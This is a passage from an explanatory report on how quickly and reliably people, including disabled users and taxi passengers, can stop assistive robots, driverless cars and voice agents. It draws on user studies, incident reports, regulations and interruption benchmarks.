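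The first study by Grice and Kemp gives some idea of how long an on-screen stop would take. Fifteen people with severe motor impairments controlled a PR2 in Atlanta from elsewhere in the United States. Between them they used seven kinds of input, including head tracking, gaze, voice and a stylus held in the mouth. Beforehand, they took a pointing test based on Fitts' law, which scores speed in bits per second. A smaller or more distant target counts as more bits. By the usual formula, a stop button two centimetres wide and 14 centimetres from the cursor counts as three bits:

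log₂(14/2 + 1) = 3

| Participant's pointing speed | Time to reach the button | Movement of an arm at 0.25 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest, 4.58 bits per second | 0.7 seconds | 16 centimetres |
| Average, 2.36 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | 32 centimetres |
| Slowest, 0.71 bits per second | 4.2 seconds | 106 centimetres |

These times exclude noticing the danger and deciding to act, and the participants were calm and used to their devices. Grice and Kemp found no significant link between pointing speed and success at the robot tasks, possibly because the robot was slow enough to limit everyone's speed. In an emergency, though, the slowest participant would be at a serious disadvantage. The designer can remove most of the aiming time by letting a click anywhere on the screen stop the robot while it moves. Users would sometimes stop the robot when they meant to adjust its course,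 which would cause a brief delay and require a second command.

### Muscle signals and head movements

The muscle-signal sleeves worked as a kind of release-to-stop control. The robot moved while the user attempted a gesture, and the software treated a relaxed or unclear signal as "rest". Because the software could misread signals, it sent a command only when at least six of the last eleven readings agreed. This greatly reduced how often it detected a gesture the user had not made.

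| Arm | False positives without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Left, five gestures | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| Right, three gestures | 8.3% | 0.5% |

Smoothing delayed each command by about 240 to 440 milliseconds, and it should delay a stop as well. If all eleven readings show a gesture and the user relaxes, six new readings have to arrive before the gesture loses its majority. At one reading every 40 milliseconds, that takes at least 240 milliseconds. An arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels six centimetres in that time.

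A designer might prefer to require a majority of readings to start the robot but only one dissenting reading to stop it. In tests on the left arm, the software misread about 9% of signals. At 25 readings a second, the one-reading rule would stop the robot by mistake about twice a second. Requiring three dissenting readings in a row would cut this to about one false stop a minute, if errors were independent, but stopping would take 120 milliseconds. In practice errors probably come in runs, so only a trial could show how often the robot would stop.

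The sleeves also slipped, and their contact with the skin changed, so the researchers retrained the software about twice a day. Daily training took around half an hour. One day, after a night without sleep, the user seemed to miss several cues. A stop that relied on the same sleeves would have been least reliable when they had shifted or he was exhausted, and unavailable when he wasn't wearing them.

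Fear may alter the body's signals too. In *Analyzing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, 80 people assembled parts alongside robots while researchers introduced faults. Early results from heart measurements show the strongest stress reactions when the robot moved incorrectly, which is when a user would most need to stop it. Researchers would need to test whether muscle-signal software trained on a calm user still works when that user is stressed.

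Head movements are easier to measure, but it is harder to keep the head still. In 2023, Evans took part in another seven-day home trial, described in *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023). A motion sensor on a chin strap measured the angle of his head. The robot moved when he tilted or turned his head more than ten degrees from a chosen resting position, and stopped when he brought it back within that range.

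Evans sometimes moved the robot by accident. This could happen when he had a spasm or looked around the room without first switching the control to idle. The sensor's estimate of his head's resting position also drifted, especially when his legs shook involuntarily in the wheelchair and made his head shake too. Drift is worse than an ordinary false command because it can disable the stop, as returning the head to rest no longer brings it within the range that stops the robot. Evans had no warning of drift until the robot moved.

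Evans had a second control, a button he could click with his left thumb to put the robot in idle mode. After the third day he did this instinctively when the robot moved unexpectedly, and the researchers no longer had to reset his daily task after an error. This is the most promising of the stops in these trials because it uses a different part of the body from the movement control. But the button also had other functions, and he chose between them with single, double and triple clicks or a long press. A frightened user should not have to count clicks, so any click should stop a robot that is moving.

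Padmanabha and colleagues also suggest software that would switch the robot to idle when the user's head moves faster than it normally does for steering. A spasm would then stop the robot, though they have not yet tested this.

### Wireless stops and lost signals

Evans's click went to a laptop, which then sent a command to the robot over Wi-Fi. If the laptop had crashed or the connection had failed, a "stop" message might never have arrived. The transmitter in a wireless stop should therefore repeatedly send a message that means "you may continue", and the robot should stop when the messages cease. The robot then stops if the user presses the button, the transmitter's battery runs out or the connection breaks.

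The designer has to choose how long the robot waits for a missing signal before it stops. Suppose that the transmitter sends 20 messages a second and that 1% go missing at random. A robot that stops after one missing message will halt about once every five seconds. If it waits until four in a row are missing, it will halt by mistake about once in 58 days of continuous use, and it will take about a fifth of a second to respond to a real stop. In practice, a thick wall or a busy network can block many messages together. Mistaken stops will then be more frequent, and a longer wait to reduce them would also delay every real stop.

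This kind of link suits a wearable button. The button can hang on the chest, where some users can press it with their chin or forearm, and it moves with them from bed to wheelchair. It does not help while it is charging on the bedside table. The robot should not start unless it is receiving the button's messages, so that the user discovers a missing connection before they need the button.

A tether avoids radio. Like the safety cord on a treadmill, it runs from the user's clothing to a switch on the machine and pulls the switch open if the user falls or moves away. This suits someone who walks behind a robot, but it does little for someone lying in bed while a robot arm moves towards them, and the arm may snag the cord.

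A robot can keep moving after it loses its signal. At a university sports event in Xi'an in April 2026, a humanoid robot grabbed a student during a dance. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes this to interference from drone signals. Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt, but staff had to pull the robot away. Interference can corrupt commands as well as block them, so the robot must treat any message it cannot verify as missing.

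### When someone else holds the stop

When a user has no reliable movement, another person has to operate the stop. That person needs to be watching and to know what the user wants.

In the *Somatic Safety* workshops, professional dancers with disabilities danced with two linked robot arms, each with its own stop-button operator. This was far better supervision than any home would have. In one session, an arm touched a dancer's back. The operator's hand hovered over the button, but she did not press it because she thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. She was right, and the dancer later described the session as one of the nicest with the robot. The same guess could be badly wrong with a user who cannot speak or pull away.

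The one emergency stop happened after someone played a recorded movement on the wrong robot arm, which came close to a dancer's thigh. For about ten seconds, people in the room grew uneasy and glanced at one another. The person running the software made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody spoke. The dancer was leaning back with her prostheses off, and the safety cushions behind her may have made it harder to get away. The operator's button stopped only that arm, and the other kept moving.

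Afterwards the group discussed whether an expert in robots or an expert in dance should hold the button. In a home, the equivalent choice is between a technician and a caregiver who knows what the user's expressions mean. The caregiver seems the better choice if they and the user agree on a signal for "stop" in advance, and if the caregiver presses the button whenever they are unsure.

Operators can also lose the remote control. On 7 September 2026, during a test in Shaoxing, China, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked out a few centimetres from an engineer, according to La Stampa's *Il robot umanoide scalcia all'improvviso*. RT en Español, part of an unreliable Russian state broadcaster, reports in *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) that the kick sent the remote flying and that the operator dodged a second kick and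 was unhurt. The developers reportedly blamed faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) also describes the loss of the remote but attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

If RT has the order of events right, the robot kept moving after the operator lost the remote. A release-to-stop remote could have halted it at that moment. Standing farther away would also have helped. The main advantage of a remote is that its holder can stay beyond the robot's reach, but this engineer was close enough for the robot to kick.

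Some operators control a robot with their own body movements. *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (Lam, 2025) describes a December 2025 video in which an engineer in a motion-capture suit tried a martial arts kick, and a Unitree robot copying his movements kicked him in the groin. He collapsed in pain. Someone else also needs a stop control, because an injured operator may be unable to use one.

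### Robots that fall when the power goes

A wheeled robot such as Stretch stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot falls because its motors can no longer correct its balance. The fall can cause serious harm. If a 50-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 390 joules, as much as a five-kilogram bag dropped from eight metres. If the legs fold freely, the drop takes about 0.4 seconds. A healthy adult might not get clear in that time, and a person who cannot get out of bed cannot move away at all.

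Engineers often hang humanoids from a frame during tests so that the robots can't tip over. heise online's *Malfunction* describes a Unitree H1 that lashed out during such a test in a Chinese factory. Engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone, a much easier decision because the frame kept it from falling. But supports can fail too. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes an H1 that thrashed so hard while hanging from a crane that the crane collapsed near the technicians.

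Homes have no such frames, so a balancing robot needs a stopped posture that is safe without power. A sensible stop would take it there in stages:

1. The arms stop, and the robot finishes or abandons its step while the legs keep it balanced.
2. The robot checks that it is not gripping or leaning on anyone.
3. It lowers itself slowly, away from people, until it is kneeling or sitting.
4. It locks its joints where it can, and then cuts the power.

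The robot should come to rest with its weight well inside the area where it touches the floor, so that a bump does not tip it over. It should not block the user's way out or hold anything hot or heavy above them.

This plan works only if the balancing software does. In Shaoxing, the suspected faults were in the control system and its sensors, which a robot also needs for balance. A robot with such faults could kick again if its power stays on so that it can kneel. A separate circuit that doesn't depend on the balancing software should therefore cut the power and let the robot fall if it doesn't slow down within a fraction of a second, or if it moves in a way that the stop does not allow. A fall is dangerous, but usually less so than letting the robot keep striking someone.

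*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found growing interest in robots that can cope with falls and hardware faults, but also that safety standards lag behind the technology. Research may eventually provide better options, but for now a user who cannot move out of the way is better off with a robot that stands on a wide, heavy base.

### Freeing someone who is trapped

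Stopping a robot arm does not release the person underneath it. Many arms have brakes that clamp when they lose power. The brakes keep the arm from dropping but also hold it against whatever it was pressing. An arm without brakes may sag onto the user.

Limiting force from the start makes both outcomes less serious. During the muscle-signal trial, a steering error caused the robot's arm and wrist to touch the user's torso, but he was not injured. Stretch limits the current to its motors, so a joint stops when it meets too much resistance. Grice and Kemp made the PR2's arms softer and slower and padded the grippers with foam. The PR2's arms also yield when pushed, but this helps only people who can push them.

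A user who is alone needs a second command that moves the arm away. ISO's emergency stop standard allows this because the stop must not disable any means of freeing trapped people, though it seems to conflict with the rule that an emergency stop holds until someone resets it by hand. The designer could let the user back the arm off with a head switch or sip-and-puff tube, slowly and with little force, along the path it came by, while every other movement stays locked. Reversing automatically is riskier, since the arm may have trapped the person on its way back from something else. If the spoon is in the user's mouth, the safest first response is probably for the arm to stay still but give way easily, so that a small movement of the head or tongue can push the spoon away.

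## Stopping a driverless vehicle from the passenger seat

A driverless taxi carries its user, so where it stops matters as much as how quickly. A passenger who feels sick wants a space at the kerb, but one whose cabin is filling with smoke may want the car to stop at once, even in the middle of the road. The stop buttons in current robotaxis mostly make the car look for a space, which suits the sick passenger better.

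### Four commands

Someone who wants a driverless car to stop could mean any of four things:

| Command | What the car does | When it helps | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the trip early | Drives to a new destination nearby | The passenger has changed plans | Anything urgent |
| Pull-over request | Looks for a safe place and stops there | Nausea or a panic attack | Fire in the cabin |
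| Stop in lane | Brakes in its current path | Fire, or a flooded road ahead | Fast traffic behind |
| Call for help | Keeps driving while the passenger talks to someone | Doubt about what to do | The passenger cannot speak, or has only seconds |

Suppose a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour) stops in its lane, braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit for a safety stop under EU rules.

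time = 13.4 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.4 seconds

distance = 13.4² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 22 metres

If the car instead keeps driving at the same speed for a minute while it looks for a space, it covers about 800 metres. On a motorway, at 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour), stopping in lane takes about 7 seconds and 105 metres, while a car that searches for a minute travels 1.7 kilometres.

The one-minute figure is an assumption. A car may find a place to pull over within seconds on a residential street, but may find none on a long bridge. Waymo and Tesla, the robotaxi companies whose controls are described below, don't give passengers a maximum time for pulling over in their guides.

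A passenger's reaction time also adds to the stopping distance. The surprised airline pilots in the stall experiment took 4.1 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 13.4 metres per second travels 55 metres in that time. Braking twice as hard would save only 11 metres, so a control that passengers recognise at once would help them more than stronger brakes.

### What the rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles that work in a fixed area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Each vehicle must give its occupants a means to request a "minimal risk manoeuvre". The vehicle must then aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared and come to a standstill "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder after a severe failure.

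This is closer to a right to request a pull-over than a right to stop in lane, because the vehicle chooses where to stop. The regulation sets no time limit for reaching that place. It also doesn't specify the form of the control, so an icon two menus deep on a touchscreen might comply. It does require vehicles to signal to occupants that they are about to stop, which covers part of the last step of the stop sequence.

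After the stop, the vehicle may move off only when its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. That rule works for a faulty sensor, but the vehicle's checks would find nothing wrong if a passenger asked for the stop because a stranger in the next seat was threatening them. In that case, someone should speak to the passenger before the vehicle moves off.

The regulation also requires a vehicle to record a list of events, which includes a remote operator's commands and the start of each minimal risk manoeuvre, but not a passenger's request for one. If a passenger pressed the button for a minute and the car did not respond, the compulsory record would not show the request. Such failures would be hard to count, but a manufacturer could fix that by logging every press.

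In shuttles with standing passengers, a sudden stop can also throw people to the floor. The regulation normally limits these shuttles' combined braking and cornering to 2.4 metres per second squared, although they may exceed this in an emergency. At that rate, a stop from 13.4 metres per second takes 5.6 seconds and 37 metres. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) updated the rules for automated parking but left the passenger's stop request unchanged.

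A United Nations forum voted for wider international rules in June 2026. UN News (2026) describes mainly duties for manufacturers, such as running audited safety management systems and monitoring vehicles on the road. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the resulting UN Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

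According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, a parallel draft for countries such as the United States has a part on safe interaction between the user and the driving system. The UN text is vague about who answers a passenger's call for help. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal to fix this in the next version. According to the summary, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. Regulators would need to settle whether the person who answers can stop the car, advise it or only watch.

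### Industry guidance and two-motion controls

American operators have had voluntary guidance on passenger stops since 2019, when an industry group, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, published *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors*. It recommends that every commercial driverless taxi have an emergency stop that is "reasonably accessible and always available". The stop is meant for a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers, or an outside event such as an earthquake or a collapsing bridge.

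When a passenger triggers the stop, the car should first check for a place out of traffic that is available immediately. If there is none, it should make a controlled stop in its lane. It could switch on its hazard lights and stay put until the operator lets it resume. The car should be able to stay still without power, and could warn passengers that other vehicles may pass close by.

The word "immediately" makes this a better emergency command than an open-ended pull-over request. A designer could define it as a time limit. If the car gives up searching for a place to pull over after five seconds, then at 13.4 metres per second it travels at most 67 metres before braking starts, and about 90 metres before it stops.

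The consortium also wanted to discourage misuse, and suggested warning labels, careful placement and "two motion activation", which could mean lifting a cover and then pressing. The same paper asked developers to consider passengers who might be unable to activate the control, but it didn't explain how to accommodate them while also discouraging misuse. A passenger with one good hand can manage two movements if the cover stays up, but one with weak fingers may be unable to lift it, which is a common problem with guards. A control that needs two movements would not count as an emergency stop under the machinery standard.

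The consortium distinguishes misuse, when passengers misunderstand the control, from abuse, when they deliberately defeat its safeguards. A second movement is also a poor remedy for misuse, because a passenger who thinks the button opens the door will lift the cover too. A clear label would help that passenger more, and so would the immediate feedback that the consortium recommends, such as a spoken message or the feeling of the car slowing down.

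Allowing passengers to cancel an emergency stop would let them quickly undo an accidental press, but a passenger who is attacking another could also cancel the stop. Operators could allow cancellation only after a support worker has spoken to everyone in the car.

A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a different industry group, published weaker guidance. *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* recommends an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both, so a car with only a call button follows the guidance. The group said the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against the risk of unexpected events in traffic. In WardsAuto, its director, Edward Straub, compares the two features to the stop and call buttons in a lift.

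A passenger in a lift stopped between floors can usually wait safely for an answer because the shaft is protected, but a call is a slow way to stop a moving car. If a passenger waits 20 seconds for someone to answer and takes another 10 to explain the problem, a car at 13.4 metres per second travels about 400 metres before anyone sends it a command. A passenger who has lost their speech may be unable to explain the problem at all. The call is valuable as a second control but shouldn't be the only one.

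### The case against stopping at once

Operators have good reasons not to let a button stop a car instantly. In 2023, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was riding in a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco when it braked hard in the middle of a junction, with nothing in front of it. It came almost to a halt in the path of another vehicle coming fast down a steep hill. The other driver slowed down, but for half a second Brooks expected an extremely bad accident. The robotaxi braked automatically, but a passenger with an instant stop button could have caused the same thing.

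Accidental presses would add to the danger. While the EU rules were in draft, DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology trade association, asked for a requirement to prevent people from activating the emergency button accidentally. A crash could also injure drivers behind the robotaxi, who have no say in whether its passenger presses stop.

Railways faced this conflict long before robotaxis. If a passenger uses the alarm on a London Underground train between stations, the train can continue to the next station, where staff can help. A robotaxi asked to pull over also keeps moving until it finds a place to stop. The delay is easier to justify on a train, which has a known place to stop and a driver who can judge the situation. A robotaxi may have to keep looking for a place, and nobody will be waiting at the kerb to help.

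The operators' argument also depends on how fast the traffic is and how often people press the button in a real emergency. Suppose that the extra minute it takes to pull over leads to a serious injury in one real emergency in ten, and that pulling over is otherwise harmless. If stopping in lane on a slow street seriously injures someone once in 10,000 times, it does less harm than pulling over as long as more than one press in 1,000 comes from a real emergency. If stopping in lane on a motorway does so once in 100 times, more than one press in ten would have to be real. These figures are invented, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the button should do different things at different speeds.

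Operators also assume that the car can choose where to stop better than its passenger can. This is usually reasonable, since the car can sense the traffic on every side. But it may not detect a fire in the cabin, and a passenger whose car has just run a red light has reason to doubt that it can assess what is safe. In those cases the passenger needs a command that limits how long the car can keep searching for a place to stop.

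### What Waymo and Tesla provide

Waymo passengers can end a ride early by tapping "Pull over" in the phone app or on the car's own screen. The car then looks for a safe place to stop unless the passenger cancels. On the car's screen, the option is under the cabin preferences, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. Few frightened people would think to look for it there, among the settings for temperature and legroom. An earlier version of *In-car features* described a "Pull over" button on the passenger screen, so either the button has moved or the earlier wording left out a step.

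Passengers in the Ojai, one of Waymo's newer models, can also ask Google's Gemini assistant to pull over, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026).

Some Waymo cars still have a steering wheel, which a frightened passenger might grab. Waymo forbids this, but if someone does it, the car comes to a safe stop and alerts support staff, according to InsideEVs' *Resisting The Urge*. Stopping the car is a sensible response to an instinctive grab, rather than letting the grab steer it. But because grabbing the wheel breaks the rules, passengers who have read them may hesitate to stop the car this way in a real emergency.

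*A Storm of Cybercabs* (Condon, 2026) reported that Tesla's Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026) describes a "Pull Over" button on the touchscreen and a physical Stop button between the dome lights.

The Stop button sends an immediate pull-over request, ends the ride and connects the passenger to a support worker. The car then pulls over as soon as it safely can, rather than stopping where it is, and this may take longer on a highway. A passenger who presses "Stop" in a smoke-filled cabin would probably expect the car to stop sooner.

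Tesla also gives conflicting advice about when to press the Stop button. One page of the guide reserves it for emergencies. Another describes it as a way to end a ride when the situation is "not immediately dangerous", then warns passengers not to use "these methods" unless there is immediate danger. The warning may refer only to the door lever, which comes just before it in the guide, but passengers should not have to work that out.

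Passengers can stop a Cybercab in its lane with the door lever. A gentle lift opens the door when the car is parked but does not stop the car during a ride. A firm pull all the way up during a ride releases the door mechanically, and the car then ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, though at high speed it may pull over instead. Tesla reserves the firm pull for imminent danger or for a car that has not stopped after a pull-over request.

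| Command | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| End the trip early | Change the destination in the app | Change the destination in the app |
| Pull-over request | App, or cabin preferences on the screen | App, touchscreen or Stop button |
| Stop in lane | No control in the passenger guide | Full pull on the door lever |
| Call for help | Support button on the screen, or app | Support button on the screen, phone or Stop button |

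Using the door lever makes some sense, because people who want to get out of a car reach for the door anyway. But to get the quickest stop, the passenger has to unlatch a door while the car is moving, which adds the risk of falling out. Tesla could offer the same stop with the door shut by adding a separate button, or by making a long press on the overhead button mean "stop in lane". The separate button would be better, since a frightened person may hold any button for too long.

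Undoing a seat belt may also stop the car. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) tells rescuers that the car stops driving itself and parks when a passenger's belt comes undone or a door stays open. Passengers should not treat the belt as a stop control, because they would lose its protection just before the car brakes, but some will undo it anyway in their hurry to leave.

### Who can reach, find and understand these controls

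The Cybercab's Stop button has a big advantage over a touchscreen because it is a physical object in a fixed place, and a regular passenger can learn where it is. But it is overhead, so someone who cannot raise an arm above the shoulder cannot press it. The door lever is lower but takes a firm pull. A gentle lift has no effect during a ride, and that may be all a passenger with arthritis can manage. For someone who can use neither the button nor the lever, the touchscreen may be the only control that works.

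A blind passenger has the opposite problem, because the touchscreen is flat and the overhead button is easier to feel. Braille on the button would confirm what it is, but only after the passenger had found it. The dome lights on either side of the button also respond to touch. Brushing one while searching does no harm, but a sighted passenger who hits one by mistake in the dark could think its glow means the press has worked.

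Blind Waymo passengers can use the phone app, which works with screen readers, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. The phone is familiar and already set up for its owner, but it may be in a bag, or on the floor after hard braking. If a passenger takes 15 seconds to find the phone, unlock it and reach the right button, a car at 13.4 metres per second travels about 200 metres before it receives the request to stop.

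With a gesture control, passengers would not have to search for a button. Researchers at the University of Maine worked with 23 blind and visually impaired people on a gesture interface for driverless vehicles. An emergency stop would need a gesture that people can remember when frightened and don't make by accident while talking or putting on a coat. It would also exclude some people with tremors or paralysis, so it would work best alongside a button.

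Deaf passengers need the car's replies in writing. Waymo's screens show the text of spoken trip updates and display a message if support staff need to call. The Cybercab's Stop button opens a voice call, which is of little use to a deaf passenger unless the support worker can also send text. Waymo's *Contact Support* offers help through the app only in English, so a tourist who speaks little English has a greater need for a stop button that works without a conversation.

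People who stay in their wheelchairs when they travel mostly cannot use these controls, because they cannot ride in the cars. Waymo's wheelchair-accessible vehicles have human drivers. The Cybercab has two fixed seats and a boot that holds a small folded wheelchair. A wheelchair user must therefore be able to move to a car seat, and cannot reach the chair until someone takes it out.

The best evidence on what a wide range of passengers would need comes from Britain. For the Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025), researchers recruited 91 people, including ten children and many disabled adults. They put each participant through three of six emergencies in a virtual-reality taxi:

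- A pedestrian tries to open the door at a red light.
- A fellow passenger falls ill.
- The taxi misses its stop and tries to drop people farther away.
- A flood blocks the road.
- The taxi catches fire and its doors fail to open.
- Another vehicle hits the taxi from behind.

Participants asked for emergency stop buttons, manual door releases and a live person to talk to. Blind participants wanted spoken guidance, and deaf participants wanted visual updates. Neurodivergent participants, such as those with autism, wanted calm, simple instructions. People with little experience of digital technology wanted physical buttons and an intercom. As in the pedestrian scenario, a passenger in danger sometimes needs the car to keep going. A stop control doesn't help then, but a support worker who can see the cabin and the street might.

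The study shows what people think they would need, but not what they could do. The researchers repeated each 10- to 15-second scene, and a moderator sat in the virtual car and prompted participants to reflect on their choices. Nobody had to find a real stop button in a real moving car. The results support having several kinds of control, but they don't show whether the Cybercab's overhead button is in the right place.

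### Getting out after the stop

Passengers in a burning car need to get out as well as stop it. The EU regulation requires automatic doors to unlock by themselves in an emergency when it is safe, and requires that passengers have a way out of a stationary vehicle. If the operator's safety plan includes remote staff, those staff must also be able to open powered doors from a distance. This could save a passenger who has stopped the car but cannot work the door.

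When a Cybercab has power, a passenger can open the door from the touchscreen or by gently lifting the lever. If the car senses an obstruction, the passenger must hold an icon on the screen until the door has opened, and the door stops moving if they let go. Someone with a tremor could find this difficult. Without power, the passenger must pull the lever fully and push the door out and up. Tesla warns that an unpowered door is heavy and will not stay open, and that a fully closed window may shatter. A strong adult can turn away from the glass, push the door open and hold it, but a frail passenger might need help from someone outside, and in a two-seat car there may be nobody else to ask.

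Staying inside the car is often safer than getting out. Waymo asks passengers to keep their seat belts on after an unexpected stop unless they urgently need to leave. This is good advice when the car is in a live traffic lane and there is no fire, but people follow it only if they know what is happening. Passengers on the stopped train at Holland Park climbed out because nobody seemed to have heard them. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane should tell its passengers, in speech and on the screen, why it has stopped, which side is safe to leave by and whether someone is coming.

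A blind passenger cannot look around to find out where the car has stopped. It may have stopped across the road from the pavement, or several streets from the destination, so the support worker should describe the surroundings before the doors open. If there is no immediate danger, it may be better to move the car to the kerb first.

### What happened on real rides

Jeremy Clarkson, a British motoring broadcaster, took a Cybercab ride in Texas for a newspaper column in November 2026. His first car never moved, and a Tesla representative told him to book another. Potter reports in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* that the second set off normally but then ran red lights and braked for obstacles that weren't there. It didn't stop at his destination. It told him it was searching for a safe place to pull over, but passed several places that looked fine to him.

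Jeremy Clarkson wrote that for about ten minutes of his ride in a Tesla Cybercab, "there was absolutely nothing I could do" (quoted in *Jeremy Clarkson tries out the Tesla Cybercab in Texas*, Renesis, 2026). Tesla's guide from two months earlier describes a Pull Over button, a Stop button and a door lever. Neither Potter nor Renesis says he tried any of them. Al Bayan's *تاكسي تسلا ذاتي القيادة يتمرد على إعلامي «توب غير» ويرفض التوقف* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report, adds that the car ignored requests to open its doors, which is a different command.

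The ride is therefore weak evidence that the Cybercab's stop controls failed. Clarkson may not have known about them, or he may have used one and left it out of the column, which was meant to entertain. If he didn't know about them, that is also a failure, because the first three steps of the stop sequence depend on what the passenger thinks and does. Tesla will also carry passengers less capable than Clarkson, who has reviewed cars for decades.

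Pressing Stop might not have helped him, because the button starts a search for a safe place to pull over, and by the end of the ride the car was already searching for one. Only a full pull on the door lever would have given the car a different command. A passenger in his position needs the search to have a time limit, and needs to hear how long it will last.

Calling for help has also had mixed results. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) describes a January 2025 video in which a Waymo car drove its passenger in circles and nearly made him late for a flight, while customer service could do little to stop it. In 2023, a journalist rang Cruise's call centre because his driverless taxi would not take him to his destination, and staff told him that the car seemed to be malfunctioning. It then stopped in the middle of the street. He got out and walked the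 remaining blocks shortly before ten at night, he wrote in Fortune (2023), and wondered how a tourist would have coped.

It is unclear whether the call centre stopped that car or the car stopped by itself. Each incident is known from one passenger's account, and companies have changed their cars and software since then, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often calls fail today. But they show why a call should not replace a stop control. The Waymo passenger reached a person who could not stop the car, and the Cruise passenger's car stopped where he could safely walk away but a blind passenger could not.

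## Stopping by voice, and stopping a voice agent

Someone who cannot reach or press a button may still be able to say "stop". The word has to pass through a microphone and several layers of software before anything halts, and each can delay or lose it. Even when the command gets through, a voice agent may stop talking but still finish the payment it was making.

### From the mouth to the machine

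Suppose that a man in his kitchen says "stop" while a voice agent is reading out his shopping order and placing it.

| Stage | What happens | How the word can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A microphone picks up the sound | He is in the next room, or a pillow covers his mouth |
| Echo removal | Software subtracts the agent's own voice | It also removes a quiet "stop" spoken over the agent |
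| Wake word | Some devices wait for a name before they listen | He leaves out the name |
| Speech detection | Software decides that someone is speaking | A whisper is too faint |
| Recognition | Software turns the sound into words | "Stop" becomes "shop" |
| Interpretation | A model works out what he wants | It takes "stop" to mean "stop reading aloud" |
| Halting | The agent goes quiet and cancels the order | Only the speech stops |

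An open microphone removes the need for a wake word, but it picks up everyone else in the room. Many newer agents listen while they talk ("full-duplex"), so a user can speak over them ("barge-in").

Barge-in can skip some of the stages. The voice bot in *TASTE2* (2026) reacts as soon as it detects a voice, before it has recognised any words. It stops generating speech and discards any audio it has not yet played. If it kept that audio, it could go on talking, because an agent can generate speech faster than it plays it.

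Waiting for the user to finish a sentence can delay a voice agent's response by seconds. *HiThink Turn* (2026) compared two rules using the same model and recordings. When the system waited until it was time to reply, it took 3.38 seconds on average to decide, and 89% of interruptions succeeded. When it could also act on the first sign of an interruption, the average fell to 1.32 seconds and success rose to 98%. The gain would be smaller for a single "stop", but a frightened person may well shout many words.

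Background noise can impair a voice agent more than tests in a quiet office would suggest. In *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on clean recordings scored 4.31 out of 5 on 13 spoken questions in silence, but only 1.10 with faint room noise. Even with so few questions, the drop is too large to put down to chance. Retraining the model with noise largely fixed the problem. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,200 simulated interruptions on three open models, and all three sometimes failed to respond when the interruptions were frequent and the setting was noisy.

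### How quickly agents fall silent

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) played 200 synthetic interruptions to five systems while the systems were talking. It also played 100 clips of a different voice in the background, which the systems were supposed to ignore.

| System | Average time to stop | Kept talking after an interruption | Answered background speech |
|---|---|---|---|
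| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.23 seconds | 10% | 93% |
| Moshi | 1.16 seconds | 26% | 21% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.42 seconds | 12% | 63% |
| Gemini Live | 2.20 seconds | 55% | 70% |
| Nova Sonic | 2.25 seconds | 71% | 1% |

GPT-4o was quick to stop because almost anyone's speech would stop it. Nova Sonic almost never stopped for background speech, but it also kept talking through most real interruptions.

These systems are old, but newer ones show a similar trade-off. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial agents on 278 simulated customer service tasks, with accents, street noise and coughs. OpenAI's agent scored 100% for responsiveness, which combines answering the user with falling silent within two seconds of an interruption. But it correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people. The agents from Google and xAI ignored 54% and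 57% of these sounds, but scored 69% and 83% for responsiveness.

Halting at every cough makes a phone agent tiresome, but it is almost desirable in a feeding robot, because a needless pause lasts only a few seconds, while a missed "stop" could knock out a tooth.

The most recently tested commercial agents are no faster. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Joi-Bench-Task*, interrupted five current agents while they were reporting results, and the agents took between 1.07 and 2.53 seconds on average to fall silent. A robot arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second would travel 27 to 63 centimetres in that time. Research systems can be faster. Chen, He and colleagues' system stopped in 0.75 seconds on the 200 interruptions from the 2025 test, although it answered only 42% of them. *D2* (2026) reports 99.5% success at handling interruptions in an earlier version of that test, with an average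 latency of 0.40 seconds.

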